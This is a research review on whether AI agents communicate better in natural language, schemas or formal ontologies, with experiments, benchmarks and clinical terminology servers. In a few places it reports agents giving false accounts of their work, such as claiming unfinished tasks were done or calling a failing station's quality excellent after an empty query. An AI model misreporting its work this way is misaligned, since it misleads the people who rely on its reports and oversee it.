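Some researchers object to natural language even where every word is familiar. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, start from the fact that a language model represents a situation internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. To send a message, it has to convert its internal state h into text. They write this conversion as a function f from the space of internal states to the space of texts, and argue that it is many-to-one:

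f(h₁) = f(h₂) for some h₁ ≠ h₂

The receiver sees only the text, so it cannot tell which state the sender was in. Its estimate, ĥ, will almost always differ from h. Zhou and colleagues add up the squared errors over T rounds of conversation, averaging over the agents j in each round:

L = Σₜ E_j ‖hₜ⁽ʲ⁾ − ĥₜ⁽ʲ⁾‖², for t = 1 to T

They conclude that this loss cannot fall to zero and that agents will diverge as a conversation continues. This is the same problem as in the grapefruit example, except that the hub is English.

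Zhou and colleagues make this case by argument and did not test it by comparing how agents perform the same task in natural language and in another medium. They cite other researchers' findings that agents lost track of long conversations, reported finishing tasks they had not done, or got stuck repeating plans and confirmations. But those findings do not separate the effect of the language from the effects of weak models or poor design. Some of them concern AutoGPT, a 2023 agent whose models were far less capable than today's.

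The mathematics also proves less than it seems to. Lost information matters only if the receiver needs it. An order for 200 kg of grapefruit leaves out nearly everything in the sender's internal state, yet it may tell the grower all the grower needs. And because L is a sum of squares, it would grow with every round even if the agents asked each other questions and their misunderstanding shrank each time.

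The objection is not an argument for ontologies either. A KQML message is also a short string of symbols, so it leaves out most of the sender's internal state. Zhou and colleagues would prefer agents to exchange vectors directly, using models trained for cooperation from the start. But different companies' models generally represent the same thing with different vectors, so somebody would again have to translate, by building mappings between vectors that people cannot read.

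Even similar models can respond differently to the same prompt, a more worrying problem that the paper mentions only briefly. Two agents may then interpret the same English sentence differently, and neither will have a reason to ask about it. Experiments would need to measure how often this matters and whether structured messages do better.

The main reply to Zhou and colleagues is that people can inspect words. If agents communicate in text and an order goes wrong, a developer can read exactly what the second agent received. Zhou and colleagues accept that natural language has "irreplaceable advantages" for debugging and monitoring, and suggest that agents could exchange vectors and produce explanations in words for people. By their own argument, however, converting vectors into words would lose information, so a supervisor would read an incomplete account of the message.

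A readable message can still be false or incomplete. An agent can report in clear English that it has finished a job it never started. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes a related problem at Eon, a cloud data company that put three specialist agents behind A2A. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it, though Eon's engineers would still choose A2A again. At more than a billion calls a month, people can read only a tiny fraction of the traffic, so software has to do most of the checking. An ontology keeps an advantage here because a program can compare a formal message with the definitions of its terms much more easily than it can check a paragraph of English.

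## Does a shared vocabulary make agents more accurate?

A shared vocabulary can make agents easier to check without making them more accurate. The early projects did not settle whether common terms improve results. Three experiments from 2026 test this directly, and agents with a shared vocabulary scored higher in all three. However, each experiment also changed other things, so it is hard to tell how much the vocabulary contributed.

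### Asking which New York

Fleming and colleagues tested a remedy for the ambiguity in a flight request such as "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday from LAX," sent by a traveller's agent to a booking agent. They propose two new layers of network software above the existing web protocols. The lower layer standardizes message envelopes, performatives and the sequences of messages. MCP and A2A already do much of this. The upper layer, called the semantic layer, deals with meaning.

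The two agents begin with a handshake. One lists the "shared contexts" it supports, the other picks one it also supports, and the first locks the choice. A shared context is a schema or ontology with a version number, such as version 2.1 of a travel context. The agents then check the content of their messages against it, and they can store the agreement for later conversations. The handshake can only find a context that both agents already have. Fleming and colleagues criticize FIPA's ontology field for much the same limitation.

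The next step is grounding, in which the software matches words in the request to the fields the context requires. A booking needs an origin code, a destination code and a date. "LAX" fills the origin field, and "next Tuesday" becomes 4 November 2025. "New York" does not fill the destination field, because it could mean JFK, LaGuardia or Newark.

The software then sends a formal query that names the field, the value and the problem: the destination code is ambiguous, and the value was "New York". Once the answer arrives, the booking can go ahead. (Fleming and colleagues also describe a way for large groups of agents to vote on changes, but did not test it.)

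The example is weak where the software converts "next Tuesday" to a date without asking, because the same paper elsewhere gives that phrase as one an agent might misread. A date field accepts any date, so nothing in the context would reveal a misreading.

The current version of the paper, which NeurIPS (2026) lists as a workshop poster for 11 December, compares the semantic layer with two simpler methods. The first has the agent guess in a single call to its model, and the second lets it decide whether to ask a question in ordinary language first. One set of tasks had 1,172 general-knowledge questions with several valid readings and 830 with one. The other had 330 flight bookings, 57 of which did not specify which of eight airlines the traveller wanted.

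| Task and model | Guessing | Free clarification | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| Ambiguous questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Clear questions, Claude Sonnet | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Ambiguous bookings, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Ambiguous bookings, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |
| Clear bookings, Claude Sonnet | 23% | 33% | 66% |

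To test whether an agent would do just as well by asking any question at all, Fleming and colleagues ran the semantic layer again without the schema's list of possible values. On a sample of 300 questions, Sonnet's score on the ambiguous ones fell from 51% to 35%, barely above the 33% it got by guessing. Its score on the ambiguous bookings stayed at 72%.

Their explanation is that the two tasks require different knowledge. An agent can notice that a traveller has not named an airline without knowing which airlines exist, but it has to know that two films share a title to notice that a question about one of them is ambiguous.

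This explanation is sensible but probably incomplete. Without the list, the agent averaged two model calls on every kind of question, clear or ambiguous, so it seems to have asked the user a question each time. The simulated user always answered correctly, yet the score hardly rose. Noticing the ambiguity therefore cannot have been the only difficulty, and the list must also have helped the agent ask about the right thing.

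With the list, the agent separated ambiguous questions from clear ones almost perfectly, averaging 2.00 calls on ambiguous questions and 1.00 on clear ones. This is probably because the list contained the possible readings of each question, so any question with several entries was ambiguous. No community can list the readings of every question in advance the way a travel vocabulary can list New York's airports, so the schema's 16-point effect is closer to a best case than to what agents would typically gain.

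On the ambiguous bookings, the semantic layer beat free clarification with Sonnet by about three bookings out of 57, and each method ran only once. The reduction in model calls, from almost three to one, is more convincing. Oddly, Gemma, a much weaker model, beat Sonnet by 16 points. The scoring rule accepts any answer that contains the correct answer or is part of it, and Fleming and colleagues have not checked the rule against human judgement.

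The simulated user never makes mistakes, so the results overstate how well both methods that ask the user would work in practice. In the ontology-matching tests, the benefit of asking disappeared when the user was wrong a fifth of the time.

The benefit also depends on how much the agents could have sent without asking. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent an error code and another a repair manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and limited their messages to 64 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The pair answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the second agent sent as much of the manual as would fit, and all 100 when the first agent sent its code before the other replied. But once the researchers compressed the manual to fit into one message, both methods answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. Some of the apparent benefit of shared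 meaning may therefore come from asking before sending.

### Pointing at the same graph

Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, remove natural language from the exchange between agents altogether. Their agents share a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things such as parts, faults and procedures, and whose links record how those things relate. Agents send each other operations on the graph. To request the repair procedure for a bearing, an agent would send:

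```
TRAVERSE FROM {Part:B-4521} VIA {addressed_by} FOR 1 RETURN SUBGRAPH
```

This tells the receiver to start at part B-4521, follow its "addressed_by" links for one step and return what it finds. A performative such as "request" or "inform" accompanies the operation, as in FIPA's language. The design is meant to prevent agents from confusing one part with another. If one agent reports a "bearing failure" in English, a second may fetch the procedure for a different bearing, and a third may then estimate the cost from the wrong list of parts.

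Ben Khaled and Monticolo's main test used 500 questions about a hydraulic press. It compared a single agent that did the whole job with three teams of agents, one communicating in free text, one in JSON (a common format for structured data) and one in graph operations. All four systems used GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B and could query the same graph. Two engineers and some software assembled the graph's 1,247 nodes and 3,892 links from a manual and 200 synthetic work orders. Three technicians then corrected 127 errors and added 89 missing links.

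| | Free text | JSON | Single agent | G2CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
| Tokens per question | 2,847 | 2,134 | 1,456 | 768 |
| Claims without support in the graph | 23% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| Reasoning steps that the log can verify | 42% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time in seconds | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The comparison is useful because every system had access to the same vocabulary, and the three teams differed in whether their messages had to use it. The gain over free text is 23 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a relative increase of 34%.

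The single agent beat the free-text team, so some of G2CP's gain comes from making up for losses caused by dividing the work. The single agent also matched G2CP's perfect score for auditability and was faster. Its token count is puzzling, because Ben Khaled and Monticolo say they counted only messages between agents, and a single agent sends none.

They also removed features of G2CP one at a time. Accuracy fell from 90% to 82% without explicit identifiers for nodes, and to 78% without limits on which types of link to follow. Both features belong to the shared vocabulary. But the largest fall, to 74%, came when messages no longer specified how many steps to search, which has little to do with what words mean. Agents then searched everything within reach and retrieved irrelevant material. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from precise instructions.

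The measure of unsupported claims favours G2CP almost by definition, because it counts a claim as unsupported if the graph does not contain it, and G2CP's agents could exchange only what they retrieved from the graph. The press was largely synthetic, so the correct answers had to come from the same graph. If a link in the graph were wrong, an agent could repeat the error and still pass the audit and receive a perfect score.

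The real cases are better evidence. Ben Khaled and Monticolo took 25 diagnoses from the maintenance logs of a hydraulics manufacturer and a car-parts supplier, and dropped four on which the expert technicians could not agree. G2CP found the correct fault in 18 of the remaining 21, against 11 for free text, and the correct procedure in 17, against 9. Most of these cases had missing sensor data or vague symptoms, so the advantage did not depend on complete, clear data. But 21 cases are too few to estimate the size of the advantage precisely, and dropping the disputed ones probably removed some of the hardest. This part of the test also did not include a JSON team or a single agent.

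G2CP's three failures show the limits of a shared vocabulary. One involved a custom-modified component that was not in the graph, another involved a kind of failure that nobody had recorded, and in the third, the technician's phrase "intermittent noise" was too vague to match to a node. An agent that can use only listed terms cannot describe an unlisted part, whereas a free-text agent can draw on its general knowledge, at the risk of making something up. Building a graph for a new field takes an estimated 200 to 500 hours.

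### Do strong models still need the structure?

GPT-4 and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024, and current models might write clearer messages. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found that message format hardly matters once the model is good enough. Six agents in a chain each rewrote a whole brief containing 12 facts, working from the previous agent's message. With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. All of them survived in ordinary prose when the instructions told agents to keep every name and number exactly, and this prose used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON.

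A small model (1.5 billion parameters) preserved between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. JSON lost many facts when the first agent converted the prose, but only another 4.7 points over the next five hand-offs, while free prose lost 21.8 points. Prose with the instruction to be exact still preserved slightly more facts than JSON by the end.

Zeng's result weakens the claim that natural language inevitably distorts messages between agents. It does not refute *G2CP*, because copying a name is easier than working out which bearing a colleague means. Zeng also replaced a correct name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chain. The wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, so structured messages pass on errors about as reliably as correct information.

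Some evidence does favor structured communication. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) reports that optimizing agents' prompts improved results by 4.3 points when the agents used fixed fields with limited options, and by 2.4 points when they filled the fields in their own words. The gain was smaller for free-form messages. This suggests that developers can improve a structured system more easily, but it doesn't show that such a system is more accurate to begin with.

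### Names that no model could guess

The case for natural language is weakest for private names, such as the station identifiers in Chethan's experiment at Siemens. While developing a factory analytics system, Chethan asked an agent for quality trends at the bonding station of a simulated production line. The agent searched the database for a station called BOND-1, but the station's identifier was S4. The search found nothing, and the agent reported that bonding quality was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of quality failures on the line that week.

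Chethan tested how often the model Qwen3-32B invents identifiers by asking it 72 questions, one for each of 12 tools in each of six industries. The model invented an identifier for 31 questions (43%) when the tools accepted any text, and for none when they accepted only values from the ontology.

The second number follows from the design, because the software rejects every value outside the list. Chethan acknowledges this and adds that a plain list of allowed values, without any further ontology, would probably have prevented most of the errors. The experiment did not test a plain list on its own, or other obvious remedies such as giving the model a few valid identifiers as examples or letting it search the factory's documents.

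The two conditions also gave the model different information. With the ontology, it was given the station names, S1 to S6, and entries with their context attached. Without it, the model had to guess the names, so the 43% measures how often one model guessed wrong. A stronger model might be more cautious, for example by looking up the stations first or treating an empty result as a possible error.

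The published counts are also inconsistent. Chethan classes 14 of the 72 free-text calls as correct and 31 as inventions, which leaves 27. In the results table, those 27 are valid queries that returned nothing, but in the text, 27 empty results are included in the 31 inventions. If the text is right, the other 27 calls have no reported outcome.

### A listed value can still be wrong

S3 is the riveting station on Chethan's aerospace line. If a user asks about bonding and the agent enters S3, the value passes the check because S3 is a valid station ID, and the database returns real figures for the wrong station. This is arguably worse than entering BOND-1, which returns an empty result that could alert the agent to the error. Chethan counts all 72 constrained calls as correct, but most of the factories had only six stations and four products, and the questions avoided ambiguous phrases such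 as "the third station".

On harder tasks, models often produce output with the right form and the wrong content. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models passed the format check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a smaller test on audio, enforcing the schema changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), by Jaideep Ray, calls this failure "wrong answer, valid schema" and argues that small models are especially prone to it because keeping to a format takes up part of their limited capacity.

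Sigdel and Baral's *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) made a fairer comparison than Chethan's by giving a model the same information about its tools as either prose or a schema. The schema reduced malformed calls but not valid but unhelpful ones. The model had only half a billion parameters and completed no tasks in any condition, so the experiment's design is more useful than its results.

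A full ontology, whose rules can expose contradictions, should catch more errors than a list does. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) tested this in *What Does an Ontology Catch?* using UniProt, a large public database of proteins. They planted errors in correct database queries and checked the queries against the ontology that UniProt's experts publish. They also recorded how many faulty queries returned nothing, since an empty result would alert an agent even without an ontology.

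| Planted error | Caught by the ontology | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 77% | 81% |
| Term of the wrong type | 55% | 80% |
| Wrong value of the right type | 3% | 47% |
| Changed meaning, such as maximum for minimum | 0% | 41% |

BOND-1 belongs in the first row and S3 in the third. A rule to retry after an empty result would have worked about as well as the ontology for inventions like BOND-1. The ontology was almost useless against mistakes like S3, because all stations are equally valid.

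Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. When seven models wrote their own queries, nearly all their wrong answers looked plausible, and the rule about empty results caught only 2.5% of them. The ontology caught 18.9% but also flagged 16.8% of the correct answers, so its warnings were hardly better than random. Many of these false alarms occurred because the ontology did not declare terms that the database used. A language model that read the question, the query and the answer was more accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones, but agents that retried on its advice changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

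### Current models and written definitions

*AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test, with 19,947 tasks given to nine current models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The tasks were based on 18 real sources of knowledge, from chemical databases to rules for configuring software. The agents worked alone, so the test measures whether ontologies help agents understand data, but not whether they help agents understand each other.

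With a search tool for retrieving relevant passages, the nine models solved an average of 38.7% of the tasks. When each agent also organized what it found into its own small ontology, the average rose to 44.8%, and every model improved. With rules from experts, the average reached 57.8%, but this is an upper bound because Shao and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same rules.

The agents' own ontologies helped most when tasks required mapping between vocabularies and least when the source already stated its rules in usable form. They added 11.9 points in chemistry and 7.1 in biology, where many tasks required an agent to connect databases from different organizations that used different identifiers. They made results slightly worse for household tasks, software policies and web interfaces. For the last two, the agents did best by writing rules in the source's own language.

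Agents that rely on an ontology do worse when it is wrong. When Shao and colleagues corrupted one element of the expert version, the success rate fell from 79.1% to 55.5% on tasks that depended on that element and hardly changed on other tasks.

Informal definitions can also help. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) tested three leading models on questions about a retailer's database. Given only the database's schema, the models answered 45% to 51% of the questions correctly. Adding a short plain-language document defining the company's terms raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, according to the summary in *GROUND* (2026), and the choice of model made almost no difference.

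These results are more consistent with the three main experiments than with the idea that structure is valuable in itself. Vocabularies helped most when they gave an agent facts it lacked, such as the name S4, the possible readings of a question or the match between two databases' identifiers. They did little to improve accuracy when the agent could already see what was missing, as with the unnamed airline. There is very little evidence that a formal ontology works better than a glossary or a plain list containing the same facts.

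Ontologies for communication are supposed to help agents whose owners use different terms, but none of the three experiments involved such agents. Ben Khaled and Monticolo's agents share one graph, Chethan's agents share one configuration file, and Fleming and colleagues supply the schema themselves. The results support having definitions, but don't show whether separate companies do better to agree on definitions in advance, translate between them or explain them to each other when needed.

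### A test that would settle it

A better experiment would give three groups of agents the same facts in different forms, as Sigdel and Baral did with tools. The first would get a glossary in plain English, the second lists of permitted values that software enforces, with the same explanations attached, and the third a full ontology with rules that software can check. A fourth group would get no definitions, to show how much the facts themselves help. In each group, half the agents could ask each other questions and half could not, to separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of conversation.

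The agents should come from companies that really do use different terms, and questions should go to another working agent that sometimes gets things wrong. The tasks should include parts that nobody has listed and definitions that have gone out of date on one side. The correct answers should come from outside the ontology, for example from whether the right part arrived or the repair worked. (The certification test by Schoenegger and colleagues could not supply them, because two agents can agree with each other and both be mistaken.)

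According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), Ray recommends reporting separately how often the output is valid, how often it is correct, and how often it is valid but wrong. Chethan's headline figure measures little more than how often the output is valid. An evaluation should also count both the tokens used and the hours people spend writing and maintaining the definitions.

The test would also have to be much larger than most of these experiments. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% takes about 900 tasks in each group, or fewer if all the groups attempt the same tasks. Chethan's experiment had 72 questions, Fleming and colleagues' had 57 ambiguous bookings, and Ben Khaled and Monticolo's had 21 real repairs.

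If the glossary did as well as the ontology, developers could write their definitions in English and skip most of the formal work. The ontology's rules would be worth that work if the ontology did better mainly by reducing answers that were valid but wrong. The UniProt results make the first outcome look more likely, at least for ontologies as experts currently publish them.

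## When a central vocabulary service becomes a bottleneck

A central service can give the same written definitions to every agent that relies on them, but somebody has to build, run and update it. The history of FIPA's ontology agent suggests that even building one is hard.

### Building the service

In 2008 Briola and colleagues looked for an ontology agent that offered all five services listed in FIPA's 2001 specification and found none. They describe four attempts to follow the standard, including their own.

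| Ontology agent | Knowledge model | What it offered | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMTEC platform | OKBC | Registering and editing ontologies, and answering questions about their structure and similarity | Matching and translation |
| AgentService platform | OKBC | Publishing, finding and maintaining ontologies, and helping agents to download ones they lacked | Matching and translation |
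| Obitko's agent, Jade platform | OWL | Editing and querying ontologies | Matching |
| Briola and colleagues' agent, Jade platform | OWL | Matching two ontologies and scoring the result | Everything else |

The COMTEC agent followed FIPA's design most closely, but by 2008 the platform it ran on was no longer available. The AgentService agent suited closed systems better than open ones, where agents belonging to strangers meet. Jade, one of the most used platforms, handled ontologies in its own way, but developers had to write each concept into an agent's code, so an agent could not adopt a new ontology while running.

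Other groups abandoned FIPA's design. Peña, Sossa and Gutierrez ran their ontology agent as a web service, which could edit an ontology and answer questions about its structure but could not map or translate. Li, Wu and Yang offered mapping and merging, but needed eight kinds of agent, including one that kept a list of synonyms.

FIPA's choice of knowledge model was part of the problem. It chose OKBC, which represents knowledge as objects with attributes, much as object-oriented programs do. By 2008 most ontologies for the web instead used OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which represents knowledge as a network of three-part statements and interprets them with a formal logic.

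OWL and OKBC ontologies can look alike but behave differently. Suppose an ontology states that only drugs have doses, and someone records a dose for a patient. A typical object-based tool reports an error, while an OWL reasoner infers that the patient is a drug, unless the ontology also states that nothing can be both. Briola and colleagues judged that converting operations on OWL ontologies into OKBC ones was not feasible. Developers therefore had to choose between following FIPA's standard and supporting the ontologies that people were writing.

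Matching was the other obstacle, since estimating whether two terms mean the same is much harder than answering questions about an ontology's structure. It could also be slow. On a laptop, Briola and colleagues' agent took less than a minute to match an academic ontology of 96 concepts directly with a bibliographic one of 15, but about ten minutes to match them through a general ontology of 4,393 concepts. The slower method raised precision from 26% to 67%, but found only six of the 83 correct mappings, compared with seven for the direct method. Speed is less of a problem now, since LogMap needed only seconds to match the much larger anatomy ontologies.

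The best way to limit the work of building a vocabulary service is to build only the parts its agents need. Agents that only need to check names do not need a matcher or a translator. Chethan estimates that writing the definitions for one industry takes four to eight hours once the facts are known, plus one to three days of research. However, those definitions covered simulated lines with 6 or 14 stations, and a real factory may have thousands of pieces of equipment.

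### Load and failure

Even a finished service can be too slow or stop working. *Middle-Agents for the Internet* (Sycara, Decker and Williamson, 1997) compared matchmakers and brokers experimentally on load balancing, robustness, privacy and how well they handled changing preferences and capabilities. Systems with brokers were more vulnerable to certain failures but coped faster when agents joined and left rapidly.

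The vulnerability arises because every exchange passes through the broker. With a matchmaker, requesters can store providers' names and reuse them. Kumar and Cohen, in *Towards a Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent System Architecture*, credit the same three researchers with recommending this as protection against a matchmaker's failure.

But a stored name can go out of date. If the provider leaves, or a less busy one joins, the requester will not find out until it asks the matchmaker again. A broker chooses a provider for each request, so it can use a new provider immediately and spread the work among all the providers. Agents that store definitions face the same trade-off, because they can keep working through an outage but may be using old definitions.

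The obvious solution is to run several matchmakers or brokers. Nodine and colleagues found that one matchmaker was enough for a few dozen agents in InfoSleuth, and then built a version with several. Each agent advertises to at least one matchmaker, and the matchmakers advertise to each other. If a requester needs only one provider and its matchmaker has none listed, the matchmaker queries the others one at a time until it gets a match. If the requester wants every suitable provider, the matchmaker queries them all in parallel and combines the lists. A limit on the number of hops stops a request from circulating forever.

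With four to eight databases, using several matchmakers instead of one changed response times by between −15% and +12%. With 16 databases and a heavier load, responses took 30% to 76% as long as with a single matchmaker. This comparison is biased toward the new design, because the single matchmaker shared a computer with all the other agents, while each of the several matchmakers had its own. A fairer comparison used several matchmakers in both conditions and tested the effect of grouping related agents at the same one. Grouping cut response times by a further 13% to 71%, because each matchmaker had fewer advertisements to search and consulted the others less often.

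Nodine and colleagues simulated larger systems. A matchmaker needed one second to check each advertisement, so with 24 providers it took 24 seconds per request and fell behind if requests arrived more often than every 24 seconds. Twenty identical copies could share the requests, but each request still took 24 seconds. Dividing the advertisements among the matchmakers was faster because they could search in parallel. Response times levelled off as the system grew to 240 providers, whereas a matchmaker that held every advertisement would have needed four minutes per request.

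They also simulated failures with five matchmakers and 20 providers. The last two columns below count only requests that received a reply.

| Average time until a matchmaker failed | Requests that received a reply | Correct provider found, if it advertised to one matchmaker | Correct provider found, if it advertised to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 61–78% | 75% | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 38–59% | 76% | 100% |
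| 15 minutes | 17–34% | 20% | 100% |

Advertising with every matchmaker keeps a provider findable, but it does not help a requester whose own matchmaker is down. In the worst case, only 17% of all requests reached the correct provider, despite the 100% in the last column. Requesters therefore need to be able to try other matchmakers. If each of the five were available a quarter of the time and they failed independently, a requester that tried them all would get a reply about three times in four.

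Kumar and Cohen wanted brokers to recover from failures without idle backups. In their design, each broker tells its neighbours which agents have registered with it and how to reach them. If the broker disappears, all the neighbours try to contact those agents, and the first to succeed tells the others so they can stop trying. The system survives as long as one broker does, although agents have to resend any requests that were in progress. Kumar and Cohen also argue that a broker should be able to refuse requests, because otherwise one faulty or malicious agent could overwhelm it.

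### Keeping every copy current

Copying a vocabulary to several places protects agents against failures, but somebody has to make sure that the copies agree. Two ontology servers with different definitions of "delivered" cannot simply combine them in the way that two matchmakers can combine different lists of providers.

While testing a platform on which several agents analysed factory data, Chethan saw three ways for the agents to diverge. They could have different tools, because one entry point to the platform offered four and another offered none. They could use different versions of the definitions, because nothing tied a conversation to a single version. They could also fill in free-text fields differently, writing "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area" for the same station. Chethan calls all of this semantic drift, although a missing tool has little to do with meaning. He gives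 no figures for how often each kind occurred.

The hardest problem to notice is probably agents using different versions of the vocabulary. Suppose the aerospace factory adds an inspection station after riveting and renumbers the line, so bonding moves from S4 to S5. An agent with the old version asks for the failures at S4, meaning bonding, and an agent with the new version reports the failures at inspection. S4 is valid in both versions, so neither agent gets an error.

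As a remedy, Chethan proposed using one version throughout a session, but did not test this rule. The service stores each version as a dated snapshot that nobody can alter. All agents in the session consult the same snapshot, and every result carries its version number. This keeps the agents consistent with each other but not necessarily with the factory. If the engineers renumber the line at noon, a session that began in the morning will keep using the old numbers until it ends. The rule also requires somebody to control every agent in the session, which is much easier within one company than between two.

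Agents also need a history of each term to interpret old records. According to *Transforming Ontology Web Language Elements into Common Terminology Service 2 Terminology Resources*, OWL is well suited to distributing an ontology but was not designed to track how concepts change. A vocabulary service has to add that history itself.

A new concept causes a different problem, because at first no version has a term for it. If an agent asks Chethan's software about a station that isn't listed yet, the software rejects the request and returns the valid names. This works well when the agent has written BOND-1 and the list contains S4, but if the right station is missing, the agent must give up or choose a wrong one.

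*Ontoserver* (Metke-Jimenez, Steel and colleagues, 2018) describes users of clinical software who cannot find a suitable code, so they select one that seems close enough and edit its label. Another person may understand the new label, but a program reads the code and acts on the wrong concept. The researchers' group has a tool that looks for labels that no longer match their codes, but it can only flag the problem after the data has been entered.

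Some vocabularies let users build new terms from existing parts. The standard code for units of measurement, for example, has a grammar for combining units, so nobody has to list every combination in advance. But the grammar also allows meaningless units, such as the one for countable things per nautical mile per second squared that Wiedekopf, Ohlsen and colleagues (2025) construct in *BabelFSH*.

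### Clinical terminology servers

Medicine has had to deal with all of these problems. Its largest vocabulary, SNOMED CT, has more than 300,000 concepts, and hospitals also use separate vocabularies for laboratory tests, drugs and billing. Many hospitals get their definitions from terminology servers, which are ontology servers for clinical codes. These servers follow Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), HL7's standard for exchanging health data. Programs mostly send them three kinds of query.

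A lookup takes a code and the name of its vocabulary and returns details of the concept. For example, looking up 118188004 in SNOMED CT returns the meaning "Finding of neonate".

A code check tests whether a code belongs to a particular set, such as the concepts an emergency department uses. The program can also send the label it has on file, and the server will check that it matches the code, which is useful because long numbers are easy to get wrong. HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, a guide for developers, introduces an example about concept 1567956, but the request printed below it contains 1576196.

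To translate a code, the server looks it up in a stored mapping and returns its counterpart in another vocabulary, along with how closely the two correspond. Each mapping works in one direction and for a stated purpose.

HL7 requires servers to accept a version number with a lookup or code check, so a program can specify which release to use. HL7 also warns developers that mappings and names can change between releases.

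Health Samurai's *Round 0* (2026) compares the speed of six servers with 50 simultaneous users. The table shows the time within which each server answered 95% of requests.

| Server | Look up a SNOMED CT code | Check a SNOMED CT code | Search SNOMED CT by text | Translate a retired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termbox | 11 ms | 11 ms | 290 ms | Skipped |
| FHIRsmith | 17 ms | 14 ms | 45 s | Failed |
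| Hermes | 62 ms | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |
| Pascal | 170 ms | 73 ms | 30.6 s | Failed |
| Ontoserver | 298 ms | 300 ms | 9.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Snowstorm | 4.8 s | 730 ms | 5.4 s | Skipped |

Most servers handled lookups and code checks quickly enough that the delay would hardly matter for an agent built on a language model. Searching was much slower, which matters because an agent that starts from a user's words has to search for a code before it can look it up. Only Ontoserver passed the translation tests. As with FIPA's ontology agents, translation was the service developers were most likely to leave out.

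These times are only a rough guide. Health Samurai ran the tests in its *FHIR TX Benchmark* on a laptop, without network delays, stored answers or additional machines to share the load. The company also makes Termbox, the overall winner, although it has published its data and test scripts. The ranking also depends heavily on the task. In the test of listing part of the SNOMED CT hierarchy, Ontoserver handled 180 requests per second and Termbox 183, while Snowstorm returned errors for 59.9% of requests.

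### Outages, local copies and upkeep

Many people who write HL7 specifications depend on one public terminology server, because their publishing tool sends codes to it for checking. Moesel (2017), in *tx.fhir.org down?*, reported at 14:31 on 11 August that the server was not responding. Three hours later, another developer wrote that all builds seemed to be breaking. A maintainer had the service running again by 20:20, but did not know why the machine had restarted or why the service had failed to start with it.

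Such problems came in clusters. According to FHIR Chat's *tx.fhir.org down?*, a user reported an outage on 10 May 2021, the server was back 52 minutes later, and users reported another outage on 2 June. Pyke (2021), in *tx server down?*, reported a third on 10 June, which a maintainer ended within half an hour by restarting the server. In between, FHIR Chat's *Term server is down* describes a day when all but one of a Swedish user's builds failed, although the server looked fine to a maintainer.

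The publishing tool can run without the server, but it then cannot check codes from the major vocabularies, according to an error message in FHIR Chat's *tx.fhir.org down*. One user reports in FHIR Chat's *Unable to connect to terminology server* that in October 2020 the tool switched to offline mode and then crashed.

These messages cannot show how reliable the server was overall, because people report outages but not normal operation. A server with a six-hour outage could still be available 99.93% of the time over a year. The damage came from the number of projects that stopped at once, although these projects were writing specifications and lives did not depend on them.

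Local copies are the best way to relieve this bottleneck. Australia's national digital health agency publishes a feed of every release of the country's version of SNOMED CT. A hospital's copy of Ontoserver can check the feed and download new releases, preferably with a ready-made index, since building one takes a lot of computing. The hospital can also add its own terms and pass the expanded version on to other servers. If the national feed goes down, the hospital can keep using the release it has, but it will have to wait for corrections. HL7's publishing tool also stores earlier answers to reduce the number of calls, although a report from HL7 (2025) shows that it still fell back on one primary server for vocabularies that no other server handled.

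Local copies don't reduce the work of preparing the vocabularies. Germany has run a central terminology server for medical research since 2023. Wiedekopf and colleagues list 20 of the vocabularies it needs. Only two routinely come in FHIR's format, and two more do in some versions. The rest come as spreadsheets, text files, OWL ontologies and several other formats, and the authoritative version of the German classification of diagnoses is a PDF. The team wrote a conversion tool that is now in regular use, but someone still has to configure it for each source and run it again when the source changes.

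The old differences between knowledge models have also reappeared between OWL and FHIR. OWL ontologies often import parts of each other, but FHIR servers support a hierarchy only within a single vocabulary. To load an ontology of human symptoms and traits, Ontoserver's developers have to merge it with the 11 others it draws on.

Mapping hospitals' private codes to a shared standard also takes work. A project begun in 2011 in Liguria, Italy, mapped local laboratories' codes to an international standard so that researchers could study patients with HIV. According to *The Representational Challenge of Integration and Interoperability in Transformed Health Ecosystems*, this took laboratory staff and informatics experts a great deal of time, and the mappings soon went out of date.

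### What language models have made cheaper

A project like Liguria's would probably need less expert time today, because language models can propose mappings and recognize synonyms. However, the evidence is mostly about accuracy rather than hours saved. LogMap's precision rose when a language model checked its doubtful mappings, and the agents in *AutoOntologyBench* did better when they wrote small ontologies for themselves. Experts still have to review the results, especially in medicine, where a nearly correct mapping can be dangerous.

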